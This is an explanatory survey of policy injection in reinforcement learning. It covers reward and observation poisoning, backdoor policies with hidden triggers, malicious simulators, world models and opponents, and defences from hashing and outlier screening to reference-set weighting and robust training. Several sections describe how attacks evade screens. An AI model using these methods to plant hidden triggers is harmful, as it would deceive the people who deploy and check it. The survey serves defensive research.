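# Defences against policy injection in reinforcement learning: screening training data, verifying policies, and the limits of both

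## What policy injection is and where it enters training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by acting and collecting rewards. Training produces the agent's policy, which maps its observations to actions and is usually a neural network. Policy injection means causing an agent to learn or carry a policy that an attacker chose. The agent may follow that policy all the time, or it may behave well until a particular signal appears and then do what the attacker wants.

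Defenders can screen the data before training, train in a way that reduces the effect of tampering, examine the finished policy, and filter or monitor it during use. Which of these they can do depends on how the attacker got in and what the defender has access to.

### Learning from rewards

Researchers usually model the agent's task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states $S$ that the world can be in, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ for reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s, a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there. A policy $\pi$ picks an action in each state, or gives a probability to each action. Its return is the sum of the rewards it collects, with later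 rewards counting for less, and the expected return is its value:

$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now. Training is a search for the policy with the highest value. Many algorithms use $Q(s, a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards.

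An online learner gathers its own experience, in the real world or in a simulator, and updates its policy as it goes. An offline learner receives a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour and does not act until training is over. Each record holds a state, an action, a reward and the next state. A defender can inspect an entire offline dataset before training, but online experience arrives step by step and depends partly on what the agent does.

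### The open form and the hidden form

Suppose a delivery robot chooses between two corridors on each trip. Corridor A has a true reward of 1.0 and corridor B a true reward of 0.6, so a well-trained robot takes A. An attacker wants it to take B. In the open form of policy injection, the robot always takes B. In the hidden form, it takes A on ordinary trips and B only when a certain marker is visible on the floor.

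The policy that the attacker wants the agent to follow is the target policy. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, gave an early formal account of how an attacker can impose one on an offline learner. (Poisoning is the general word for altering the rewards, observations, dynamics or records from which an agent learns.) Their attacker may change the recorded rewards and nothing else. The attack succeeds if, on the poisoned data, the target policy's action beats every alternative in every state by a margin $\varepsilon$:

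$$Q(s, \pi^{\dagger}(s)) \ge Q(s, a) + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and every } a \neq \pi^{\dagger}(s)$$

Here $\pi^{\dagger}$ is the target policy. Ma and colleagues proved that, for a learner with finitely many states and actions whose dataset contains each state-action pair at least once, some change to the rewards achieves this for any target policy. They bounded the smallest sufficient change from above and below, and both bounds grow in proportion to the sum of the margin and the target policy's shortfall from the best policy. In the corridor example, with a margin of 0.1, that sum is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. If each trip is a single decision, the two bounds are equal, and no recorded reward has to change by more than 0.25. A defender who knows how large a change an attacker can make therefore knows something about which target policies the attacker can reach.

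The mathematics of policy injection was studied before it became a security concern. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, considered an interested party who attaches extra rewards to states so that an agent will act in the party's interest. They called this problem policy teaching and showed that finding the best incentives is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Zhang, Parkes and Chen (2009), in *Policy teaching through reward function learning*, studied the narrower problem of inducing one policy fixed in advance. When the party knows the agent's own rewards, this reduces to a linear program, which is easy to solve. The difficulty lies in choosing which policy to induce, so an attacker who already has a target policy avoids it.

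Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, applied the phrase "policy teaching" to attacks in which the attacker changes either the rewards or the transition probabilities. In their setting too, changing rewards is always enough to produce the target policy. Changing transitions is harder and sometimes cannot produce it. They also covered online learners, which may never settle on one policy, and counted an attack on them as successful if the share of steps on which the agent departs from the target policy shrinks towards zero. Their attacker knows the true rewards and transitions from the start. They describe this assumption as standard in the literature, but real attackers may not meet it.

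"Policy poisoning" and "policy teaching" usually refer to the open form of policy injection, while papers on the hidden form use the terms "backdoor policy" and "Trojan policy". A test-time attack is different from both forms. The attacker alters the images that a fixed policy receives, which provokes a wrong action, but as Ma and colleagues point out, the policy itself does not change.

Anyone who measures the true reward will notice the open form, because the robot earns 0.6 per trip instead of 1.0. An evaluation that reuses the poisoned records could miss it, because B scores higher in them. The hidden form is hard to detect even by measuring the true reward. The robot earns 1.0 on trips without the marker, as an untampered robot would, and if the marker appeared on one trip in a hundred, the average would fall only to 0.996.

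### A formal definition of the backdoor policy

The clearest definition comes from Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*. It starts from an optimal policy $\pi^*$ running in a clean environment, one that the defender trusts to contain no trigger and no poisoning. The states that $\pi^*$ reaches there with non-zero probability form its support, $T$. (With continuous states the exact statement is that $T$ is the smallest closed set that has probability one.) The attacker then prepares two things, a backdoor policy $\pi^{\dagger}$ and a trigger function $f$. On the support the backdoor policy is a perfect copy:

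$$\pi^{\dagger}(s) = \pi^{*}(s) \quad \text{for all } s \in T$$

Outside $T$ it may do anything, subject to a smoothness condition that keeps its output from changing too abruptly between neighbouring states. The trigger function supplies the push from inside $T$ to outside it. At each step it looks at the history of states and adds a disturbance to what the agent perceives:

$$s_t^{\dagger} = s_t + f(s_{0:t}), \qquad a_t \sim \pi^{\dagger}(s_t^{\dagger}), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

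The last term contains the true state $s_t$ because the robot is still at the same fork between the two corridors, and only its camera image has changed. When the attacker wants nothing to happen, $f$ is zero.

Clean testing therefore cannot expose such a policy. Two policies that agree on every state they can reach produce the same distribution of runs, so no number of clean trips can distinguish them. The definition does not specify how bad the behaviour outside $T$ will be, and behaviour inside $T$ constrains it only through the smoothness condition.

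Bharti and colleagues add a small example in which a trigger raises the immediate reward but lowers the total return. The optimal policy in their toy MDP earns nothing on the first step and 1 on every step after that, for a return of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, or 99 when $\gamma = 0.99$. A single trigger on the first step makes the agent take a different action, which earns 1 immediately and nothing afterwards, without any further interference. A monitor that checked only the reward on the triggered step would record an improvement.

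*ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) applies the same definition to learned controllers in mobile-phone networks. Other work keeps the idea but changes the trigger. In *PolicyCleanse* (2022), the trigger is a particular sequence of moves by an opponent in a competitive game. *Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers* (2025) considers triggers that change the system's transition probabilities without changing the agent's view of the system.

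A looser definition compares returns instead of actions. *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) sets three conditions: the backdoor policy's return must be nearly as high as a normally trained policy's when the trigger is absent, it must fall as much as possible when the trigger is present, and the normally trained policy's return must be about the same in both cases. The third condition distinguishes a planted trigger from an image that would confuse any network.

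The two definitions give different results for in-distribution triggers, which are combinations of elements that look ordinary in the environment but almost never occur together by chance. Suppose the robot's trigger is two yellow boxes beside a red cone, and this arrangement comes up by accident once in a million trips. The state then lies inside the support, so a robot that takes corridor B there does not match the optimal policy on all of $T$. Its policy therefore fails the strict definition of a backdoor policy but meets the looser one, because the accidental loss averages less than a millionth of a reward unit per trip. Clean testing could in principle catch this robot, but only if the tester ran enough trips to encounter the arrangement and then noticed one odd choice of corridor.

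### Entry points

An attacker needs control of at least one of the following. Several attacks combine two or more.

- Rewards. The attacker changes the numbers that score the agent's actions, as in the work of Ma and colleagues. Where human judgements supply the reward, as they do for many language models, whoever controls those judgements controls the reward.
- Observations. The attacker alters what the agent perceives during training, typically by adding the trigger to a few inputs. One of the two attackers in the TrojDRL paper has tampered with the training environment and controls the observations and rewards that the agent receives, but cannot touch its actions.
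- Simulator dynamics. Many agents train in simulators that outsiders wrote. Common robotics simulators take in actions and return states, while the user computes the rewards elsewhere, so a malicious developer may never see a reward. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, proved that a backdoor is possible even so. Their simulator interferes with how some of the agent's actions take effect and with superficial details of the states it returns. They then moved a policy trained this way onto a real wheeled robot, which crossed an intersection safely without the trigger and accelerated into a collision with it.
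- Recorded datasets. An offline learner accepts whatever is in the file. An attacker who can edit the file before training needs no access to the training run.
- Other agents in training. Developers often train against or alongside agents that they have downloaded. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Fox in the Henhouse*, showed that such an agent can plant a backdoor through its own legal moves, with no access to the victim's observations, rewards or network.
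- The weights of a supplied policy. If a company outsources training or downloads a finished policy, the supplier controls everything about how that policy came to be. Bharti and colleagues expect this situation to become common, because training a good policy takes resources that many users lack.

The last route gives the attacker the most power. It also leaves the defender the least to inspect, because the user never receives any data and so may have no poisoned data to find.

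### How much tampering it takes

Kiourti and colleagues describe TrojDRL as the first training-time Trojan attack on deep reinforcement learning. They tested it on six Atari games, using a 3-by-3-pixel trigger in a corner of the screen. For attacks aimed at one chosen action, they could poison as few as 20,000 of 80 million training states (0.025%), and the resulting policies took that action 99% to 100% of the time when the trigger was present. In Breakout, with the trigger continuously on screen, a normally trained policy lasted an average of 723 states before losing a life, whereas the policy from the strongest targeted attack lasted 24. Without the trigger, the two policies lasted 613 and 660 states, a difference well within the spread between runs. The attacks needed little poisoned data, but the attacker could write directly to the observations and rewards inside the training loop.

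Liu and colleagues, in a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, studied an attacker without that access. Their headline figures are 3% of the training data corrupted, a peak success rate above 90%, and victim returns cut by more than 80%, which are the upper end of a wide range. The trigger was an opponent that did nothing for four steps in a row, and they tested it in three two-player Atari games with two learning algorithms and two network designs. With 3% of the data corrupted, the trigger worked 91.3% of the time on a Boxing agent with a memory-equipped network, the most vulnerable combination, and 31.4% of the time on a Pong agent without one, the least vulnerable. Returns fell further when the opponent used the trigger more often. The Boxing agent's average score dropped from 82.6 to 13.1 when trigger moves took up 30% of the game, but only to 67.9 when they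 took up 10%.

The attack was also less hidden than the term "backdoor" implies. In one Pong setting, the victim scored 18.9 against a clean opponent after untampered training and 15.3 after training at the 3% level. Liu and colleagues argue that training scores vary anyway and that a defender would struggle to tell such a run from an ordinary one. That is plausible if the defender has no clean run for comparison, but less so if they have several.

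The 0.025% is the share of states that an intruder overwrote, along with their rewards. The 3% is the setting that controls how often a rival player, acting within the rules, starts its trigger. Because the two figures measure different things, the higher one doesn't show that attacks have become less efficient. The change in access matters more to a defender than the change in percentage, since a check for altered rewards or illegal inputs would find nothing in the second case.

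### What a defender may hold

Kiourti and colleagues tried defences built for image classifiers and found that access limits the defender too. Two of these, spectral signatures and activation clustering, are meant to detect poisoned examples by the unusual traces they leave inside the network. Both require the training data, which a customer who outsourced the training does not have. A third, Neural Cleanse, is designed to reconstruct the trigger from the model alone. Even with the training data, activation clustering failed to separate the poisoned inputs from the clean ones, which Kiourti and colleagues attributed partly to the small number of poisoned inputs.

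Bharti and colleagues assume a defender who cannot retrain the policy but can run it in a safe environment. *ORAN-DEFEND* assumes a defender with less access, who can see the policy's inputs and outputs but not its weights, and can collect a limited number of clean runs in a test cell. A defender with much more control, over both an offline dataset and the training that follows, can aim for a certificate, which is a proven bound on, for example, how many records can be poisoned without changing an agent's action. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) developed certificates of this kind in *COPA*.

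A defender may hold more than one of the things in the table, and some defences need two of them.

| What the defender holds | Defences it makes possible | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Screening records and rewards before learning; training methods that limit the effect of poisoning, some with certificates | Gives no protection against a policy that somebody else trained on other data |
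| Weights of the policy | Reconstructing possible triggers; pruning or retraining the network; formally checking it against a specification, a precise statement of what it must or must not do | A search can miss a trigger of a kind it was not built to find |
| A clean environment | Learning what normal observations look like and filtering out the rest; retraining on clean experience, if the weights are available too | Contains no trigger, so it yields no examples of the triggered behaviour |
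| Black-box access only | Testing behaviour on chosen inputs; placing a filter in front of the policy; monitoring its actions in use | The defender can wrap the policy or withdraw it, but cannot inspect or repair it |

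## Screening datasets, rewards and simulators before training

A defender can stop policy injection before training begins by screening the training material. The simplest checks use only a file's origin and require no knowledge of the task. Others require the defender to know the limits of the reward, know what normal records look like, or have a small set of trusted records.

### Provenance

A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and changing a single reward in the file produces a different one. A supplier can publish the fingerprint and sign it with a private key. The user recomputes the fingerprint from the downloaded copy, checks the signature, and rejects the file if the fingerprints differ or the signature is invalid. The same procedure works for datasets, simulator code and network weights, because it doesn't require interpreting the file's contents.

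A valid signature means that nobody has altered the records since the supplier signed them, but the records may already have been false by then. If someone at the delivery company changed corridor B's rewards before the company signed its logs, the false logs would still have a valid signature.

*Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Man and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who either provides or processes shared data. If the original contributors sign their files, a hash check detects tampering by a processor, but not data that a provider poisoned before signing. On Walker2D, a simulated walking robot, the agent scored 3,132 after training on clean data, 438 when the attacker had access to the whole dataset, and 952 when the attacker had access to only 1% of it. By these figures, a defender could verify the origin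 of 99% of the records and still be open to a serious attack.

Simulators have the same gap. Checking a hash would expose an altered copy of an official release, but it wouldn't expose a simulator that the developer made malicious before signing and releasing it.

### Limits on rewards

A range check rejects any record whose reward is smaller or larger than the environment can give. If rewards for corridor trips range from 0 to 1, the check rejects a record that gives corridor B a reward of 50. The check takes almost no computation. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, report that earlier backdoor attacks relied on rewards far outside the environment's natural limits and failed once those limits were enforced.

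Their own attack, adversarial inception, stays within those limits. It inserts the trigger into recorded observations and replaces actions that earned high returns with the attacker's chosen action. In the corridor example, it would rewrite the record of a trip through A that earned 1.0 as a trip through B with the marker visible, keeping the reward that the environment gave for A. The attack reached a 100% success rate in several environments under constrained rewards and had little effect on ordinary performance.

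The open form of policy injection can also stay within the limits. Under the bound from Ma and colleagues, it is enough to lower corridor A from 1.0 to 0.75 and raise B from 0.6 to 0.85, and neither new value looks unusual.

A stricter check recomputes each reward from the recorded state and action. It would return 0.6 for corridor B and expose both examples. But the defender needs to know the reward function, and an attacker who also edits the recorded states may be able to make the whole record consistent. When the reward is a person's judgement, such as a customer's rating or the preference labels used to train language models, there may be no function to recompute it with.

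### Outliers among transitions

An outlier detector computes how far each recorded transition lies from the rest of the data and rejects any beyond a set threshold. The simplest kind checks one feature at a time, for example by rejecting any speed more than three standard deviations from the average. A joint detector checks combinations of features. A sequence check tests whether the recorded next state could plausibly follow from the state and action before it.

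Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *CS-GBA*, designed a backdoor for offline datasets that gets past screening that checks one feature at a time. The attacker may alter the states, actions and rewards of up to 5% of the transitions. The trigger is a value that is high but well within the normal range, placed where it contradicts the features that usually move with it. For the delivery robot, this could be a fast wheel speed recorded alongside the motor current of a robot that is barely moving. Either number would be ordinary on its own. The attack is mainly designed to defeat the caution built into offline algorithms such as conservative Q-learning (CQL), which penalise actions that the dataset does not support, so it keeps the planted actions close to those already in the data.

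They place the triggered states in a low-density region of the joint distribution, so a detector that flags rare combinations of feature values might do better than a range filter. However, clean data also contain rare combinations, and there are a great many of them when a state has dozens of features.

The attack by Zhou and colleagues is harder for any outlier detector to catch because it makes the data more ordinary. It finds short sequences of behaviour that are rare in the dataset, such as turns in driving data full of straight roads, and makes small changes to them until they resemble common ones. The agent then never learns the rare behaviour properly. In most of the experiments, each change stayed within 5% of the size of the original state or action.

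Their theory explains why a few sequences matter so much. Let $C$ be the largest ratio between how often the learned policy visits a state-action pair and how often the dataset contains it. For a sequence of $l$ steps, the corresponding ratio can be as large as

$$C_{\tau} \le C^{\,l}$$

and the upper bound on the error in the learner's value estimates grows in proportion to it. With $C = 2$ and five steps, the factor is 32. This is a worst-case bound and not a prediction, but the measured damage was large. Across four tasks and four learning algorithms, poisoning 1% of the data cut returns by an average of 83%, or 90% when the attacker could use a trained network to pick out features of the data. The attacker here wants the agent to do badly and has no particular target policy in mind. A screen sees only the records, however, so small edits of this kind would be just as hard to spot if they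 served a more specific goal.

Zhou and colleagues tested GradCon, an existing anomaly detector, as a screen on three simulated robot datasets with 5% of the data poisoned. Its average precision was 7.8%, its recall 24.8%, and its F1 score, which combines the two, 12.5%. They contrast this with F1 scores above 87% on other kinds of data. If 500 of 10,000 records were poisoned, a detector with that precision and recall would flag about 1,590 records and catch 124 of the poisoned ones. Picking 1,590 at random would catch about 80. On clean data, GradCon's F1 score was 12.0%, which is hard to interpret because clean data contain nothing to find, but the detector evidently reacted in much the same way to both. This is a poor result for one detector borrowed from another field, and it is weaker evidence about detectors built for sequences. Zhou and colleagues propose checking sequences for consistency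 but have not tried it.

A defender who discards every unusual record risks harming their own dataset, because this resembles an alternative attack that Zhou and colleagues tested, in which they deleted the rare sequences. They found deletion less damaging than altering the sequences.

Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025), in *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, drop the usual limit on changes to each record and cap only the total change across the dataset. They make the largest changes to the records with the largest temporal-difference errors. This error is the gap between the value the learner predicted for an action and the value implied by the reward and the next state, and it indicates how strongly a record will affect the learner. On Walker2D, the strongest version of the attack cut the return of a CQL agent from 3,718 to 681. Implicit Q-learning,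 another offline algorithm, never lost more than a third of its return.

The experiments do not support the abstract's claim that these changes evade statistical and spectral defences, because they measured only the trained agents' returns and included no detector. There is some reason to doubt the claim, since concentrating changes on a few records makes them easier to notice individually. The paper also overstates the new method's advantage over the older one, which has a fixed limit per record. In one of the seven CQL settings the older method did more damage, leaving a return of 859 against 924, although the paper says the new method wins in every configuration.

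### Comparing the data with a trusted reference set

The checks so far test whether a record is possible or typical. A defender with a small set of trajectories known to be good (a trajectory is the full sequence of records from one run) can instead test whether new data resemble them.

Pandian and Baheri (2025), in *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, build this comparison into behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy recorded actions and makes no use of rewards. The ordinary version treats all trajectories alike and copies the poisoned ones as faithfully as the honest ones. The weighted version rejects nothing outright but makes suspect trajectories count for less. Pandian and Baheri describe the main dataset as a mixture,

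$$p(\tau) = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{clean}}(\tau) + \alpha\,p_{\text{bad}}(\tau)$$

where $\tau$ is a trajectory and $\alpha$ is the contamination level. Multiplying each trajectory's loss by $p_{\text{clean}}(\tau)/p(\tau)$ would turn an average over the contaminated data into an average over clean data. Nobody knows these two probabilities, so the method estimates their ratio in three steps.

1. Train a discriminator, a neural network that receives a trajectory and outputs a number $d$ between 0 and 1. It learns to output high values for reference trajectories and low values for those from the main dataset, and it sees equal numbers of each.
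2. Convert each output into a weight, $w = d/(1-d)$, limit the weight to between 0.001 and 2, and freeze it.
3. Train the policy on the main dataset with the weighted loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \sum_{t} -\log \pi_{\theta}\!\left(a_t^{(i)} \mid s_t^{(i)}\right)$$

The inner sum is small when the policy $\pi_\theta$ gives high probability to the actions recorded in trajectory $i$. Giving those actions low probability raises the loss a lot if the trajectory's weight is large, and hardly at all if the weight is tiny.

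The conversion in step 2 works because, with equal numbers of each kind, a perfect discriminator would output $d = p_{\text{clean}}/(p_{\text{clean}} + p)$. Dividing $d$ by $1-d$ then gives $p_{\text{clean}}/p$.

| Trajectory | Discriminator output $d$ | $d/(1-d)$ | Weight after limiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like the reference set | 0.8 | 4 | 2 |
| Could be either | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Suspect | 0.1 | about 0.11 | about 0.11 |

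Before the limit is applied, the trusted-looking trajectory counts 36 times as much as the suspect one, and afterwards 18 times as much. A weight of 4 should be rare. If the reference set matches the clean part of the main data, no true ratio can exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the contaminated fraction of the main data. A true ratio of 4 therefore requires at least 75% contamination, and at 20% contamination the maximum is 1.25. If a defender sees many weights of 4 in a mostly clean dataset, either the discriminator is faulty or the reference set is unrepresentative.

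Pandian and Baheri prove a bound on how far the weighted loss can stray from the loss on clean data:

$$\text{gap} \le \text{sampling error} + B(1+C)^2\,\delta_d + B\,E_{\text{clip}}$$

Here $B$ is the largest possible loss, $C$ is the upper limit on the weights (2 in the experiments, and unrelated to the $C$ of Zhou and colleagues), $\delta_d$ is the discriminator's average error, and $E_{\text{clip}}$ measures how much the limits distort the true weights. They describe the guarantee as independent of the contamination level, which holds if $C$ is at least $1/(1-\alpha)$. For $C = 2$, that means contamination of 50% or less. The bound is also useful only if the discriminator is very accurate. With $C = 2$, an average error of 0.05 adds $0.45B$ to the bound.

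Pandian and Baheri ran experiments on four simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper and Walker2d) at contamination levels of 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. They corrupted the data by flipping positive rewards to negative, adding light noise to states, shuffling next states in the later parts of trajectories, and adding heavy noise to actions. The weighted method kept over 80% of its clean performance at contamination levels up to 60%. The performance of ordinary cloning fell roughly linearly and would be about 52% of its clean level at 60% contamination. The weighted method beat the best of three alternatives in over 93% of comparisons. The exceptions included light state noise in Ant and HalfCheetah, where it did 3% to 7% worse.

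On HalfCheetah with corrupted actions, the weighted method still scored more than 10,000 at 100% contamination, against about 2,500 for ordinary cloning. Pandian and Baheri say that the discriminator identifies the corrupted trajectories, but that doesn't explain this result, where the method's advantage is greatest, because there were no clean trajectories left to favour. The choice of data may have contributed. They took the reference set from expert trajectories and the training data from medium-quality datasets, so the discriminator could have been sorting trajectories by skill as well as by corruption.

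The corruptions also resemble sensor faults more than deliberate attacks. None of them plants a backdoor, and if a method ignores rewards, the flipped rewards could affect it only by changing the weights. An attacker who keeps poisoned trajectories close to clean ones would push their $d$ towards the clean value, and the weights would then stop separating the two. A trajectory with one triggered step among a thousand normal ones might have the same effect, even if the attacker made no effort to disguise it.

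This method depends entirely on the reference set. Pandian and Baheri suggest collecting it while engineers are commissioning or supervising a system, and they used 20% of the expert trajectories for theirs. They did not test a much smaller, biased or poisoned set, but the way the weights are calculated suggests roughly what would happen.

If there are very few trajectories, the discriminator can memorise them. It will then give low scores to everything else, honest or not, so the weights will carry little information.

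A biased reference set does more specific harm by reducing the weight of honest data it doesn't cover. Suppose it contains only daytime trips by the delivery robot, and 10% of the main data are honest trips at night. If the night trips score $d = 0.1$ and the day trips score 0.5, the night trips' share of the total weight falls from 10% to about 1.2%. The robot hardly learns to drive at night, even without an attacker.

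A poisoned reference set can make the method increase the influence of poisoned data. If poisoned trajectories make up 5% of both sets, their true weight is 1 and the screen leaves their influence unchanged. If they make up 10% of the reference set and 5% of the main data, their weight is 2, and the defence doubles their influence. In a reference set of 50 trajectories, 10% is five trajectories. But people can inspect 50 trajectories by hand, sign them and store them separately, which would be impractical for the main dataset.

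### Simulators, world models and supplied agents

In online training, the defender can instead inspect the simulator that generates the experience, or the agents that take part in it.

The simulator attack of Rathbun and colleagues gets past both reward checks because the rewards are genuine. Physics checks also miss it, because the simulator correctly simulates the action it substitutes for the agent's choice. With the trigger in 1% of training steps, policies for three simulated robots took the attacker's action in 92% to 99% of triggered states. In four Atari games, with the trigger in 0.3% of steps, the figure was at least 97%. For one of the robots, the simulator interfered in only a further 0.3% of steps.

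A defender could replay logged steps in a second, trusted simulator to look for mismatches between the chosen action and its effect. But developers introduce similar effects on purpose through domain randomisation, which randomly varies a simulator's physics and appearance so that policies will cope with the real world. Rathbun and colleagues point out that an attacker can hide among these variations. They know of no existing defence that applies directly, and they offer advice rather than a tested screen. They recommend using simulators whose code can be read, whether open-source or in-house, and scanning that code for malicious behaviour, though they call this "not infallible". A reference set from the same simulator would not help, so it would have to come from real hardware or an independent simulator.

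Users cannot screen a simulator by reading its code when the simulator is a neural network. A world model is a network that compresses observations into an internal state and predicts how that state changes after each action. A user can download one and train a policy inside its predictions. *When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) showed that a poisoned world model can plant a backdoor in a policy that the user trains from scratch, even with the user's own rewards and clean data. On a simulated walking task, the resulting policy scored 961 without the trigger, about the same as a policy trained in a clean world model, and 42 with the trigger.

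They also ran the checks that a careful user would run on clean data, comparing four poisoned world models with seven clean ones. The checks measured how well each model reconstructed its observations and predicted the next one, and how closely its predicted internal states matched those it computed after receiving the actual observation. Three of the four poisoned models fell within the normal range on every measure, and the fourth stood out clearly. The poisoned group's median was slightly worse on all of the measures, so a larger comparison might find a usable difference. However, most users would not have seven clean models for comparison, and none of these checks shows the triggered behaviour.

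A more active scan searches for a small change to the input that drives many different observations to the same internal state. Riaño and colleagues adapted DECREE, an existing scanner of this kind. The adapted scanner separated poisoned from clean models when given the internal state that the attacker had chosen, but a real user would not know that state. Without it, poisoned models scored 0.66 to 0.95 and clean ones 0.28 to 0.95, so no threshold could reliably separate them.

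Retraining a suspect world model on clean data before using it did not solve the problem either. After moderate retraining, the final policy earned 952 without the trigger and 17 with it. Much more aggressive retraining removed the trigger's effect, but the policy then earned only about 670 without the trigger. Users may accept that loss if they have strong reasons for suspicion, but they are unlikely to accept it as a routine precaution.

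In the attack by Liu and colleagues, the downloaded opponent leaves no irregular record. After its trigger moves, it loses on purpose if the victim responds as the attacker wants, so the victim really does earn the extra points. In the run they plotted, the victim's returns, game lengths and training losses looked much like those of a clean run. Liu and colleagues tested no screen for such opponents and left anomaly detection to future work.

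Liu and colleagues mention a weakness that a screen could exploit. The malicious opponent has to keep track of its own score and switch between several behaviours, which takes slightly more than a plain neural network can do. A user who accepts only network weights in a standard format, and refuses any accompanying program code, would block the attack in its present form. The researchers expect later work to look for ways to remove or hide the score-tracking and switching.

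### What screening costs the attacker

Range checks and file hashes stop attacks that depend on impossible rewards or on editing a file in transit. Attackers can get around them, but only with more access. According to Rathbun and colleagues, inception attacks work directly on the stored training data, which often requires malware on the training machine with access to its memory. This is much harder than changing a few numbers in a shared file.

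Hiding an attack also makes it somewhat less reliable. When Riaño and colleagues replaced a visible red patch with very faint noise as the trigger for a robot-arm task, the attack still took control, but the arm's success rate without the trigger dropped from 78% to an average of 45%, with wide variation between runs. An ordinary performance test would have caught many of those models. The attack by Zhou and colleagues also weakened as the attacker's access shrank, reducing return by 70% instead of 86%.

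Provenance records can also be used to bound how much of the data one dishonest supplier could have poisoned. If no supplier contributed more than 1% of the trajectories, that bound is 1%. When the number of poisoned trajectories is small enough, voting certificates, which come from training many policies on separate parts of the data, can provide a guarantee about the agent's actions.

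## Training methods that limit the effect of poisoned data

Screening will miss some poisoned data, so a defender may also use a training method that limits the harm from what remains. Every such method assumes some limit on the attacker. One defence assumes that attackers change rewards only as much as they need to. Others assume a maximum number of trajectories, records or episodes that the attacker controls, and their guarantees weaken as that maximum rises.

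### Working back from poisoned rewards

Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, designed a defence against the open form of policy injection. Their attacker knows the whole environment and wants the target policy to beat every other policy by a margin $\varepsilon$. Among the reward functions that achieve this, it picks the one closest to the true rewards in least-squares distance. The learner sees only the poisoned rewards, but it knows the environment's transitions, so it can identify the target policy as the best policy under those rewards. It then considers every true reward function that would have led this attacker to the observed rewards, and picks the policy with the best worst-case performance across them.

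In the corridor example, the smallest attack with a margin of 0.1 lowers A's reward in the data from 1.0 to 0.75 and raises B's from 0.6 to 0.85. A robot that relies on these figures takes B and earns B's true reward of 0.6.

A defender who knows the margin notices that B leads by exactly 0.1, which is what a cheapest attack would produce. The true rewards could then be any pair of the form

$$(0.75 + x,\; 0.85 - x), \qquad x \ge 0$$

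Here $x = 0$ means that nobody tampered with the data, and $x = 0.25$ gives the actual rewards. If the robot takes A with probability $p$, its expected true reward is

$$p(0.75 + x) + (1-p)(0.85 - x) = 0.85 - 0.1p + x(2p - 1)$$

When $p$ is below one half, a large enough $x$ can make the expected reward arbitrarily low. When $p$ is one half or more, the worst case is $x = 0$, where the expected reward is $0.85 - 0.1p$, which is highest at $p = 0.5$. The robot therefore tosses a coin and earns 0.80 on average, whatever $x$ is. This recovers half of the reward lost to the attack. If the data were clean, however, the coin toss would earn 0.05 less than choosing B, which is worth 0.85.

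With many states, the learner marks as suspicious each action that loses to the target policy by exactly $\varepsilon$ when it replaces the target's action in one state. It then solves a linear program:

$$\max_{\psi}\; \langle \psi, \hat{R} \rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle \psi^{\dagger(s,a)} - \psi^{\dagger},\, \psi \rangle \ge 0 \;\text{ for every suspicious } (s,a)$$

$\hat{R}$ is the observed reward function, and $\psi$ is a list of how often a policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits counting for less. $\psi^{\dagger}$ is the list for the target policy, and $\psi^{\dagger(s,a)}$ is the list for the same policy with its action in state $s$ changed to $a$. The constraints push the learner's behaviour towards the actions the attacker had reason to make look worse. Banihashem and colleagues proved that the resulting policy's true return is at least as high as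 its return under the observed rewards. In the corridor example, both are 0.80.

They also bounded the loss compared with the truly best policy. If actions do not affect which states come next, and $\hat{\Delta}$ is the defended policy's shortfall from the target policy under the observed rewards, then

$$\text{loss with defence} \le \max\left\{\hat{\Delta},\; \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{loss without defence} + \varepsilon) + \hat{\Delta} - \varepsilon\right\}$$

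For the corridors this gives $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.4 + 0.1) + 0.05 - 0.1 = 0.20$, which is exactly the loss from the coin toss. In other environments the defended policy can do worse than the target policy it was meant to improve on.

All of this depends on the attacker making the smallest change that works. Suppose the attacker instead sets the rewards to 0.85 for A and 0.95 for B, an attack about 8% larger than the smallest. B still leads by 0.1, so the robot chooses between A and B by coin toss, but the defender now believes that the robot will earn at least 0.90 when it really earns 0.80. An attacker could also widen the lead to 0.2, with observed rewards of 0.70 for A and 0.90 for B. A defender who is sure that the margin is 0.1 then finds no suspicious action, concludes that the data are clean and sends the robot down B every time.

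A defender who doesn't know the margin can set a ceiling on it. The defence then works as well as if the margin were known, but only if the ceiling is at least as high as the real margin. Otherwise it does nothing. An attacker can defeat a ceiling of 0.2 by choosing a margin of 0.3, which means changing each reward by 0.35 instead of 0.25. Setting the ceiling very high can reduce the defender's reward when the data is clean. If A were truly worth 0.2 and B 1.0, a defender with no ceiling would choose between them with equal probability and earn 0.6 on average instead of 1.0.

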